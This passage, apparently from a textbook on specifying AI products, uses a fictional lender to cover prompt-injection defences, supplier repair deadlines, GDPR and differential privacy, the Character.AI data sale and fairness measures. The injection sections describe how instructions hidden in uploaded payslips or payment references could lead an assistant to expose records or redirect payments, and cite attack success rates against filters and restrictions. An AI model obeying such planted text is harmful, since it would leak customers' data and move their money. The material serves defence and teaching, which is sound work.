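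The attack resembles SQL injection, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands to the database separately from the form's contents, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) explains that this fix does not work for a language model because the model receives its instructions and the document as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two.

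David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using its authority on their behalf. If nobody can make the model immune to such tricks, the team has to limit its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument and describes filtering alone as treating a symptom.

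### Why a filter gives no guarantee

A filter, often itself a language model, checks text for injected instructions before the text reaches the assistant. It can catch familiar wording with little compute, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many other ways.

Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, which included filters and special training. For most of them, the reported attack success rate was close to zero against a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

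Filters also remove text that the product needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in which web pages and documents also contained helpful instructions, such as a request to log in first. Without a defence, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when nobody attacked, and 38% of attacks succeeded. One filter cut successful attacks to below 1%, but the agent then completed no tasks. With another filter, the agent completed 60% of tasks, but 27% of attacks succeeded.

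The lender can still use a filter to stop careless attempts and alert its staff, but every requirement should hold even when the filter fails.

### Replacing a success rate with a limit on consequences

"At most 1% of injection attempts succeed" looks like a good requirement, because it has a measure and a limit. But an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has an invented 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

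1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A script can submit 100 documents in minutes. Among 10,000 applications a month, they might not even stand out.

Real attempts are not independent, since some attacks never work however often they are repeated and others improve with practice. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Because repetition still helps attackers, *SecPO* (2026), which trains a model to resist injection, tests it with up to 800 attempts per task.

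A success rate also leaves out the damage. The lender replaces it with this:

*Whatever text an uploaded document contains,*

- *the assistant can read only the record of the customer who is logged in;*
- *the assistant cannot change a payment unless the customer confirms the change on a separate screen;*
- *the lender pays out at most 2,000 on an income that only the assistant has read, and at most 20,000 a day on all such loans together.*

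An attacker who succeeds once can now take 2,000, and one who succeeds 50 times in a day can take 20,000. The lender can decide whether it could bear that loss, which it could not do with a rate of 1%. An attacker could also use up the daily total and send honest applicants into the queue for a loan officer. This is a smaller problem, and an alert at 10,000 gives staff time to react.

The team can test these limits without inventing attacks. It replaces the language model with a short program that requests every forbidden action, and checks that the surrounding software refuses each one. This simulates a model that an attacker controls completely. The team still needs people to try to break the assembled product, because they may find a route of attack that the team missed.

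### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. At the lender, the software takes the customer's number from the login and attaches it to every record lookup, so the model cannot retrieve anyone else's record. David C quotes a stricter rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Someone who sends an applicant one cent has no right to see the applicant's record, so the model should not have access to that record while it processes the payment reference.

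Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is looser, allowing an agent to combine at most two of three things within one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as with a person's approval. The lender's first design combined all three without requiring approval.

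The lender therefore splits the assistant into two models. One model reads the uploaded document but has no access to records and cannot take actions. It can return only an amount and a pay period from a fixed list. The other model talks to the customer and can request actions, but it never sees the document, so instructions in a payslip cannot reach it.

The document can still supply a false number. Girrens and Wang point out that an attacker does not need to plant an instruction if the agent takes the right action with the wrong account number. Likewise, the lender's reader might return 5,000 for a payslip that shows 3,000. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling every value with how far the software may trust its source. A value that depends on several sources gets the label of the least trusted one, so a summary of an untrusted document is also untrusted. The software blocks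 any action that requires a higher label than the value has.

The lender labels an income from a payslip as untrusted until it passes a check that does not involve the model, such as a match with the salary payments that the applicant's bank reports directly. The software also turns every page into an image before the reader receives it. This removes most text that a person could not see, as the hazard analysis required. The reader would still accept a forged figure in the visible text, as a loan officer might.

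Confirmation is the last barrier before a consequential step. The software should build the confirmation screen from the exact values it is about to use, because a summary by a misled model may be wrong. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a banking assistant whose policy forbids it from treating text in an invoice as permission to redirect a payment. If the assistant breaks this policy, a screen that shows the payee's name and account gives the customer a chance to notice.

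The lender also has to choose who confirms each detail. A customer can confirm a new payment date, because a wrong one would harm them. But an applicant who has doctored a payslip will also confirm the income on it, so a loan officer or the bank has to confirm income.

### What these defences cost in useful work

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that uses such labels and tests it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. However, when nobody attacked, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions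 in it, which the labels forbid.

Girrens and Wang's agent writes its whole plan before it opens any document. With this defense alone, attackers succeeded in four of 949 attempts. Adding label checks stopped those four attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. That is a large drop for stopping four attacks, although an attacker who had studied the design might have found more attacks that worked.

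In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the planning model can declare exceptions before it sees any untrusted text. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Both successes came from the same case, in which the user told the agent to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If a user asks the agent to obey a document, labels can protect that user only by blocking the task. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, the agent completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 67% for a similar agent without such checks. There were only 16 tasks and the margin of error was about 19 percentage points, so the difference means little.

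Loosening the checks makes agents somewhat more useful but lets some attacks through. *CapLite* (2026) reports that removing the component that checks each action's values raised its agents' task completion rate by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. That is a 1.4% success rate, which will not deter an attacker who can try again.

Other results are less favourable to restrictions. In Li and colleagues' test, CaMeL, a system that fixes its plan in advance, completed none of the 60 tasks because every task required a change of plan. However, the researchers had told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which a real product can do. The evidence on Progent, which checks each action against written rules, is contradictory. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack tailored to Progent did no better,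 though they used a small model and one type of attack. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction with its own adaptation of Progent, which also reduced the task completion rate by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Restrictions seem sound in principle, but a team cannot assume that a particular implementation works.

The lender will probably lose less than these benchmarks suggest, because payslips don't need to contain instructions for the lender's assistant. The lender should still measure the loss, and might require that at least 95% of genuine payslips pass without a loan officer's help. The remaining 5% would be up to 500 cases a month if each application had one payslip. These would include unusual but genuine documents, such as a letter in which an employer asks the lender to disregard the payslip for May.

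### Time limits for suppliers and repairs

The lender bought most of its product, including the language model, some of the training data and many software libraries. Any of these can contain a flaw or something an attacker planted. The lender cannot inspect how a vendor trained a model, so it depends on contracts, its own tests and an accurate list of components.

Security researchers and software makers record tens of thousands of new flaws every year, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. A team that treats every notice as an emergency will wear itself out, so the lender sorts them by whether attackers already use the flaw. Its time limits are invented:

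| Supplied part | Requirement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any component with a flaw that attackers already exploit | The lender installs a repair or switches off the affected function | 48 hours after public notice |
| Any component with another serious flaw | The lender installs the repair | 14 days after public notice |
| Language model | The vendor announces a change, and the lender repeats its security tests before switching | 30 days before the change |
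| Training data | The lender goes back to a model trained without the suspect data | One day after the suspicion arises |
| Software libraries | The component list matches what is running | One hour after each release |
| All suppliers | The supplier tells the lender about a security incident | 24 hours after discovery |

The first two time limits start when the notice is published. If they started when an employee read it, a team could gain time by neglecting its inbox. The option to switch a function off matters when the vendor has no repair ready. If the payslip reader is switched off, loan officers read the documents until the repair arrives.

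The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds legal deadlines for manufacturers of hardware and software products on the EU market, including cloud services on which a product's functions depend. The lender's website alone probably falls outside the Act, but a smartphone app that contains the assistant may well fall inside, so a lawyer should check. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a repair or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

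The first standard for the Act appeared on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as general principles covering a product from design to the end of support, and says more than 30 other standards are in preparation. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it. The lender can use the standard to organise its work, but it sets no limit for the payslip reader.

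For the reporting duty, the lender writes: *an employee who can decide whether to report is on call at all hours, and the first warning goes out within 20 hours of the lender learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the app.* That leaves a four-hour margin before the deadline. The lender rehearses the reporting procedure twice a year, on a Saturday night. It also logs every action that the software refuses, within limits that protect customers' privacy. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of refused requests may reveal one before it works.

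## Privacy requirements for collected and revealed data

A log of refused actions helps the lender notice attackers, but it also stores what customers typed and uploaded. Personal data can leak from any copy, so a team can find its privacy requirements by tracing the data from the application form to final deletion.

The limits in this table are invented:

| Point | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
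| Collection | Every stored field has a written purpose, and every field kept for scoring makes the scores more accurate | Retrain the model without each scoring field in turn and compare the errors |
| Training | An outsider who sees the model's scores can tell whether a given borrower was in the training data at most 60% of the time, whoever the borrower is | Attack the model as an outsider would |
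| Prompts | The language model receives no payments from a bank statement except salary | Upload 500 statements with invented payments to clinics and landlords, then search the prompts for them |
| Logs | Only staff who handle a case can open its documents, and the text of conversations disappears after 30 days | Try to open 100 files from a staff account with no cases, and search daily for older text |
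| Suppliers | The language-model vendor does not train on the lender's data and deletes them within 30 days | Check the contract and an outside auditor's report |
| Deletion | Within a month of a valid request, the customer's data are gone from the database, the logs and the suppliers' systems | Delete an invented customer and search for the name everywhere, including backups |

The requirement on prompts also protects other people who appear on the statement, such as the applicant's partner. The test for suppliers is the weakest because the lender cannot search a supplier's computers.

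Deletion has exceptions because the law requires the lender to keep some records, such as the scoring system's logs. Deleting a record from the database also does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, so the lender retrains the scoring model every quarter on the current database.

### Data protection by design and the impact assessment

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets two duties that cover most of a product team's privacy work: data protection by design and data protection by default. Protection by design means that a company has to build safeguards into a product when it decides how the product will work. Protection by default means that the standard settings may use only the data each purpose needs, which limits how much data the company uses, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

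Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before a company starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Automated credit decisions based on profiling are a standard example. The assessment must describe the processing, justify why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and list the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing.

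Both duties still apply. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, refer to both, although they cover online platforms rather than lenders. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single EU list of processing that needs an assessment, along with a common template. A lawyer should check whether the proposal has become law before the team chooses a form. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the DPIA with the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment in one 64-page document, which could save the lender from describing its product twice.

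Companies rate their own risks in these assessments, and authorities may disagree with the ratings. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35. The lender can make its ratings easier to defend by attaching a test result to each one. For example, a low rating for staff misuse of bank statements means little unless someone has tried to open the files.

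### Whether a tool helps teams find privacy risks

Many teams have no privacy expert to write the assessment. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that guides other practitioners through it. Users describe the product, list its intended and unintended uses, work out what data it needs, choose from 12 types of privacy risk, and propose measures against them. One version is a worksheet. In the other, the language model GPT-4.1 suggests uses and risks, and asks questions to prompt ideas for measures.

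The researchers recruited 24 people who work on AI products and randomly assigned 12 to each version. Each participant assessed one of two imagined products, a meeting assistant or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. They had 25 minutes to identify three risks and 15 minutes to plan measures. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports from 1 to 6 without knowing which version had produced them:

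| Experts' average rating | With the language model | Worksheet only |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan deals with the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

A rating of 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree", so the worksheet group's plans were mediocre. Participants rated their own plans more favorably, judging them effective for 78% of the risks.

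The comparison supports adding a language model to the worksheet, but it does not show how much either version helps, because no group worked without the tool. Participants could also copy the model's text into their reports, so the higher ratings may partly reflect GPT-4.1's writing rather than better judgement by participants. The experts rated only the three risks in each report and not the ones it left out, although a missing risk is the bigger danger for the lender. One participant said developers might keep such reports from their managers to avoid getting into trouble for having missed something.

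### How models reveal data, and how to test for it

*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) distinguishes direct leakage, in which someone obtains the data itself, from indirect leakage, in which someone infers facts about the data from a model's behaviour. Access controls can stop direct leakage but not indirect leakage, because even permitted users can learn about the data from the model's answers.

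A language model can leak data by reproducing text it was trained on. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a common test. Testers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They also counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. Every ordinary model in Google's Gemma family reproduced some text. If the lender trains its assistant on old conversations, it can run the same test on them. The test finds only text that someone tries to extract, so the lender's simplest option is not to train on conversations.

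A model can also reveal whether a particular person was in its training data, which testers check with a membership inference attack. Models tend to make more accurate and more confident predictions about records they were trained on. The tester takes the records of 1,000 borrowers from the training data and 1,000 others, and guesses "member" whenever the model's prediction is especially close to what the borrower did. Random guessing would be right half the time. Membership itself can be sensitive. For example, if the lender trained a model only on people who had missed payments, knowing that someone was in the training data would reveal that they had missed one.

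An attack's average accuracy can hide people who are badly exposed. If the attacker is always right about ten borrowers in 1,000 and guesses at random about the rest, the average accuracy is only 50.5%. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each record separately. They attacked two ready-made models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL, using health records from pregnant women. For the most exposed record, the attack was right nearly 100% of the time. This is why the lender's 60% limit applies to every borrower. Testing a single record takes more work, because the tester must compare many versions of the model trained with and without it.

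The assistant could also repeat one customer's data to another, even if it never trained on either customer's data. This can happen when software stores an answer and reuses it for the wrong person, or when a document search covers all customers. To test for it, the lender gives an invented customer an unmistakable detail, such as an employer called Quillfeather Lamps, and then asks for it from other accounts in 10,000 ways. Even if the name never appears, the true rate could be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 15 leaks in 50,000 monthly conversations. The lender therefore also relies on the security rule that the software, not the model, decides whose record the assistant can read.

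### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests can find leaks but cannot prove there are none. Differential privacy sets a provable limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Suppose the lender publishes that 40 borrowers missed a payment this month. Someone who knows about every borrower but one, and knows that 39 of them missed a payment, can deduce that the last borrower did too. The lender can prevent this certainty by adding a random number to the total before publishing it.

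The formal definition, as *Power Mechanism* (2025) gives it, compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised computation M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results Z,

Pr[M(D) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ Z].

No result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of the data as with the other. Smaller values of epsilon (ε) give stronger protection. At ε = 0, the result would not depend on the data, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

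Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a certain borrower was or was not in the data. After seeing the result, the observer's certainty that the borrower was in the data can be at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε):

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At epsilon 8, the formula guarantees almost no protection against an observer who starts from even odds. If the observer starts from a chance of 1 in 1,000, their certainty could reach at most about 75% at epsilon 8 and would stay below 0.3% at epsilon 1. Known attacks usually fall short of these limits. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) includes epsilon values of 10 and 20 in its experiments partly because weak guarantees can still reduce the success of real attacks. A team that relies on this reduction should report the attack results as well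 as epsilon.

For a count, the random number typically has an average size of 1/epsilon. The lender's total of 40 would be off by about 1 at epsilon 1 and by about 10 at epsilon 0.1. To train a model privately, engineers limit how much each record can change the model at each step and add random noise to the change. Most such methods also allow a small term, delta, on the right-hand side of the formula. Delta is roughly the chance that the formula's limit fails.

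### What the guarantee does not cover

A differentially private model can still learn facts about groups. If seasonal workers repay less often, the model can learn this and give a seasonal worker a lower score. That score would be almost the same if the worker's own record had never been in the data. Strobel and Shokri treat such general patterns as what a useful model should reveal. A seasonal worker may still feel that the lender has inferred too much, and needs fairness rules and limits on use for protection.

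The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2, but it protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person, so someone whose details appear in several sequences has weaker protection. If the lender treated 12 monthly statements from one borrower as separate records, each with an epsilon of 1, the borrower's own epsilon could be as high as 12. Epsilons also add up when a company publishes several results from the same data.

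A private computation protects only the data it processes, so private training does not protect a payslip in a log file. A team that privately fine-tunes a bought model protects its own data but not the text that the vendor trained on, as the VaultGemma team points out. Programming errors can also break the guarantee. The lender should therefore specify the whole claim, for example *"epsilon is at most 2 per borrower for each version of the scoring model and at most 8 over a year"*, and still run the membership attack.

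### What privacy costs in accuracy

Privacy protection can take very little accuracy from simple statistics. *Access Denied* (2025) looked at private tables of correct and incorrect decisions, which auditors use to check an algorithm. With more than 5,000 people, the results were reliable even at an epsilon of 0.05. With 1,000 people, reliable results required an epsilon of about 0.5. The lender could publish such a table each month, though the figures for group B's 2,000 applicants may need a higher epsilon than the overall figures.

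Language models lose much more. VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, was the largest openly released language model with fully private training when it appeared:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B (private) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

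The developers estimate that privately trained models perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, but the recall test found no copied text. Private training may not explain the whole performance gap with Gemma 3, which also uses a newer training recipe.

A private model may make more false statements as well as know less. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 2021 model, on Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics that were new to the model, the original articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training, 33.8% at epsilon 16 and 31.6% at epsilon 8. The figure was 32.9% without training on those articles, so at epsilon 8 the model seems to have learned nothing useful about them. On science topics, the drop was smaller,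 from 56.1% to 53.5% at epsilon 8. The exact figures may not apply to current models, but the lender should not expect private training to teach its assistant rare facts. The assistant can look up facts in the contract instead.

The effect of private training on model performance is not always clear. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that private training made a fine-tuned model better at predicting general text. However, the ordinary version had memorised nearly all of its training data, so a less overtrained model would have been a fairer comparison.

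Results on tabular data matter more for the scoring model. Alrawajfeh and colleagues built PrivTab, which learns from simulated datasets how to make predictions from a private summary. On 33 real datasets, it outperformed two standard private methods at strong and moderate privacy levels, though one of them, a small neural network, matched it when the privacy guarantee was weak. PrivTab took about 10 milliseconds to fit a dataset, while the others took minutes. The lender could try it quickly, but it should compare the result with its current model on its own loans, separately for groups A and B, because the noise can affect small groups more.

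### Other ways to protect personal data

Collecting less data is the most reliable protection, since nobody can steal or sell data the lender never had. The lender could get only records of salary payments from the applicant's bank instead of three months of statements. With less data, the score may be less accurate, and some tests, such as those for bias, may need data the lender would prefer not to hold.

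Removing names and account numbers reduces the damage from a casual look at a file, but the data is not anonymous if someone can identify a borrower from what remains, such as a birth date, a postcode and a loan of 7,350. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies that found simple anonymisation insufficient. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) went out for public comment this year, so the lender should expect the official advice to change.

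Synthetic data are invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones. They are useful for testing software, but the program that generates them may copy real people too closely. Adding differential privacy prevents this but makes the data less accurate. *TabKDE* (2026) measured how far the columns of synthetic data differed from the real ones and found an error of about 17% for one private method, compared with 1.56% for its own non-private method. The privacy noise probably doesn't cause most of that gap, because the error was still 17.46% at epsilon 100, a setting that adds hardly any noise. The lender should compare the same method with and without differential privacy before it blames privacy for poor results.

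Processing documents on the customer's device keeps them out of the lender's logs. For example, a phone could read a payslip and send only the income. But the customer controls the phone and could change that number, so the lender would still have to confirm it. Several lenders could also use federated learning, training a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of customer records. *FSL-BDP* (2026) notes that this does not fully remove the privacy risk in credit data, and adds differential privacy to the training.

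Access limits take little effort to set up and keep curious employees from viewing the data, but they don't prevent indirect leakage. They also depend on the company that sets them, and that company may be sold.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI runs a service on which people talk to invented characters, often for months. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The sale also included chats with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, users' IP addresses, and risk scores the company had given some users. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

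State attorneys general asked for nine conditions on the use of Character.ai's user data, but the draft sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 16 November, the company signed a $10 million contract with a buyer formed three days earlier. The contract required a court order letting the chats move without new consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company's privacy promises to the buyer would end when the sale closed. Forty-two attorneys general objected, partly because the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests.

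The same buyer won the auction in December with a bid of over 32 million dollars. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the data move with the platform so people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is planned for 7 and 8 December. The company's reason is fair for users who want to keep their chats, and excluding minors is an improvement. But adults who trusted the old policy had no say in who would own their conversations.

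A European lender's customers would have more protection, because a buyer that handles their data has its own duties under the GDPR, including the duty to respond to deletion requests. The lender can still prepare by adding a requirement for transfers:

*Before any customer data pass to a new owner, the new owner accepts the existing limits on use and storage in writing, and every customer has 30 days to download or delete their data, except for records that the law requires the lender to keep.*

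The lender can rehearse this once a year with invented customers. It cannot be sure the requirement would be followed in a bankruptcy, when an administrator or a court may make the decisions and creditors want their money. The storage limit is more dependable because it takes effect while the company is still solvent. At 50,000 conversations a month, a lender that never deletes any would have 1.8 million to sell after three years, while one that deletes them after 30 days would have about 50,000.

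## Fairness requirements and the choice of measure

The lender can compare how it treats groups A and B only if it knows or can estimate who belongs to each, which conflicts with collecting as little data as possible. It also has to decide what to compare. A team that picks a fairness measure from a software library may end up measuring something other than the harm it wants to prevent, so the choice should start with the harm:

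| Harm | Measure that fits it |
|---|---|
| The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | Share of such people refused, in each group |
| Few people in a group get loans, whatever the reason | Approval rate in each group |
| The lender approves a loan that the borrower cannot repay | Share of approved borrowers who default, in each group |
| The assistant gives one group worse answers | Share of questions that end with a correct, usable answer, in each group |
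| The assistant demeans a customer | Number of demeaning replies, with a strict limit for every group |

Equality is the wrong goal for demeaning replies, because an assistant that insulted both groups equally often would pass.

### Three measures applied to the same loans

Suppose that 80% of group A's applicants would repay a loan, and 60% of group B's. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In one month this gives:

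| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 6,400 | 1,200 |
| Approved and would repay | 5,760 | 1,080 |
| Approved and would default | 320 | 160 |
| All approved | 6,080 | 1,240 |

Three common measures compare different parts of this table. In the formulas, P(x | y) means the share of y for whom x is true.

- Equal approval rates: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The rates are 76% and 62%, a ratio of 0.82, so the measure fails.
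- Equal error rates: P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B), and P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B). The rates are 10% and 20% in both groups, so the measure holds.
- Equal reliability of approvals: P(repays | approved, A) = P(repays | approved, B). Of the approved borrowers, 5.3% default in group A and 12.9% in group B, so the measure fails.

Researchers usually call these measures statistical parity, error rate balance (or equalized odds) and predictive parity.

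### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed both findings. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The paper showed that when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect rating that is equally reliable for both must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

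Her equation follows from counting. For one group at the lender, let p be the share of applicants who would repay, m the share of those whom the lender refuses, w the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, and r the share of approved borrowers who repay. Out of N applicants, the lender approves p(1 − m)N people who repay and (1 − p)wN who default. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved borrowers is therefore

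(1 − r)/r = (1 − p)w / [p(1 − m)],

and rearranging this gives

w = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m).

If the error rates and the reliability were equal, w, m and r would be the same in both groups, but the equation could not hold for both because p/(1 − p) is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. With w still at 20%, making approvals as reliable in group B as in group A would require the lender to approve 240% of the people in group B who would repay, which is impossible.

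The conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate or if the lender never approves anyone who would default. A perfect model would never approve a defaulter, but it would still approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. When repayment rates differ, equal error rates produce equal approval rates only if the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes it useless for predicting repayment.

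Approval rates and reliability can both be equal across groups, but error rates will then differ. If the lender approved half of each group and 95% of the approved borrowers in each group repaid, it would refuse 41% of the people in group A who would have repaid and 21% of those in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result at about the same time, for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Suppose each score means the same chance of repayment in both groups. If the groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect, they cannot have the same average score both among people who would repay and among people who would not.

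Chouldechova also points out that approvals can be less reliable in one group than in the other even when a score means the same in both. If everyone approved in group B scores 82, while half of those approved in group A score 82 and half score 98, the repayment rate will be 82% in group B and 90% in group A. This difference would not show up under the lender's accuracy requirement, which applies to scores from 80 to 84 in each group separately.

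### Arguments for each measure

A lender can check for equal approval rates from the first day, because the check doesn't require repayment data. The measure makes sense if groups repay at different rates because of injustice, or if a society wants groups to share a benefit equally. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

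In lending, the objection is that a loan can hurt the borrower. To approve 76% of group B, the lender would need to approve 280 more people. Even if these included all 120 refused applicants who would repay, the other 160 would default, raising the default rate among group B's borrowers from 12.9% to 21%. The lender could instead lower group A's approval rate to 62%, but it would then refuse at least 800 more people who would repay, without helping anyone in group B.

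When error rates are equal across groups, people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to, so this measure addresses the harm of wrongful refusal. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against one half of the measure, equal false positive rates. In the COMPAS dispute, a false positive was a defendant who was rated high-risk but not rearrested. In lending, it would be an applicant who was refused but would have repaid.

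These error rates depend on who applies. Suppose 1,600 very safe borrowers from group A start applying, and the lender approves them all. It still wrongly refuses 640 people in group A, but they are now 8% of the group's applicants who would repay, down from 10%. This opens a gap with group B, even though the lender treats every earlier applicant as before. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unfair treatment.

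Equal reliability means that an approval carries the same risk in both groups, so the lender does not give one group more unaffordable loans. But a lender can achieve it by being far too strict with one group. If it approved only 500 people in group B, and 474 of them repaid, those approvals would be about as reliable as in group A, but the lender would have refused 726 of the 1,200 people in group B who would repay.

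### When nobody knows who would have repaid

The example can show equal error rates only because its figures are invented. A real lender would not know how many of the 1,920 refused applicants in group A and the 760 in group B would have repaid. It could calculate approval and default rates, but not the share of good applicants it refuses.

A lender could find out whether refused applicants would have repaid by approving a random sample of them, but it would lose money on most of the loans. Of 100 refused applicants in group B, about 16 would repay and 84 would default. Smaller test loans would reduce the losses. Sampling only applicants just below the cut-off would also cost less, but the lender would learn nothing about people with much lower scores. Credit records can show whether a refused applicant repaid another lender, but only if the applicant got a loan elsewhere, and the interest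 rate may have been different.

Repayment data can also carry past injustice into the model. If lenders used to charge group B more for the same loan, the higher instalments will have caused some of its defaults. A model trained on those records then treats defaults caused by unfair prices as evidence about the borrowers. Equalising error rates does not correct this, because errors are measured against the recorded defaults. The lender can look for the problem by comparing borrowers from both groups who had similar incomes, interest rates and instalments.

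This objection suggests that the lender should examine its prices and loan sizes as well as its approvals. It does not justify approving everyone the model would refuse, since a person who defaults because of an unfair price is still in debt.

### Choosing a measure for the lender

The lender decides that the main fairness harm is refusing people who would repay, and it limits defaults as a second protection. For refused applicants, it still uses the judgement of two loan officers in place of repayment records.

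It does have to change the denominator. Its first version of the requirement divided wrongful refusals by all applications. In the example, that would give 8% for group A and 6% for group B, as if group A were worse off, although people who would repay face the same 10% risk in both. The new version reads:

- *Of the applicants whom two loan officers would approve, the software refuses at most 1 in 100 in each group, and the two rates differ by at most half a percentage point.*
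- *At most 15 in 100 approved borrowers default in each group.*
- *If group B's approval rate falls below 80% of group A's, the team finds and reports the cause within a month.*

The first limit can be much lower than the 10% in the example because the officers cannot know who will repay either, and many people who would repay look risky on paper. The third line is a warning threshold, not a target. Its 80% comes from a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for employment in 1978, and the lender's ratio of 0.82 would barely pass.

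### Repairing an unfair result

A team can change the data, the training, the decision rule or the process around the model, but it should find the cause of the unfairness first. If fortnightly incomes cause the wrongful refusals, a better form field will help more than any change to the algorithm.

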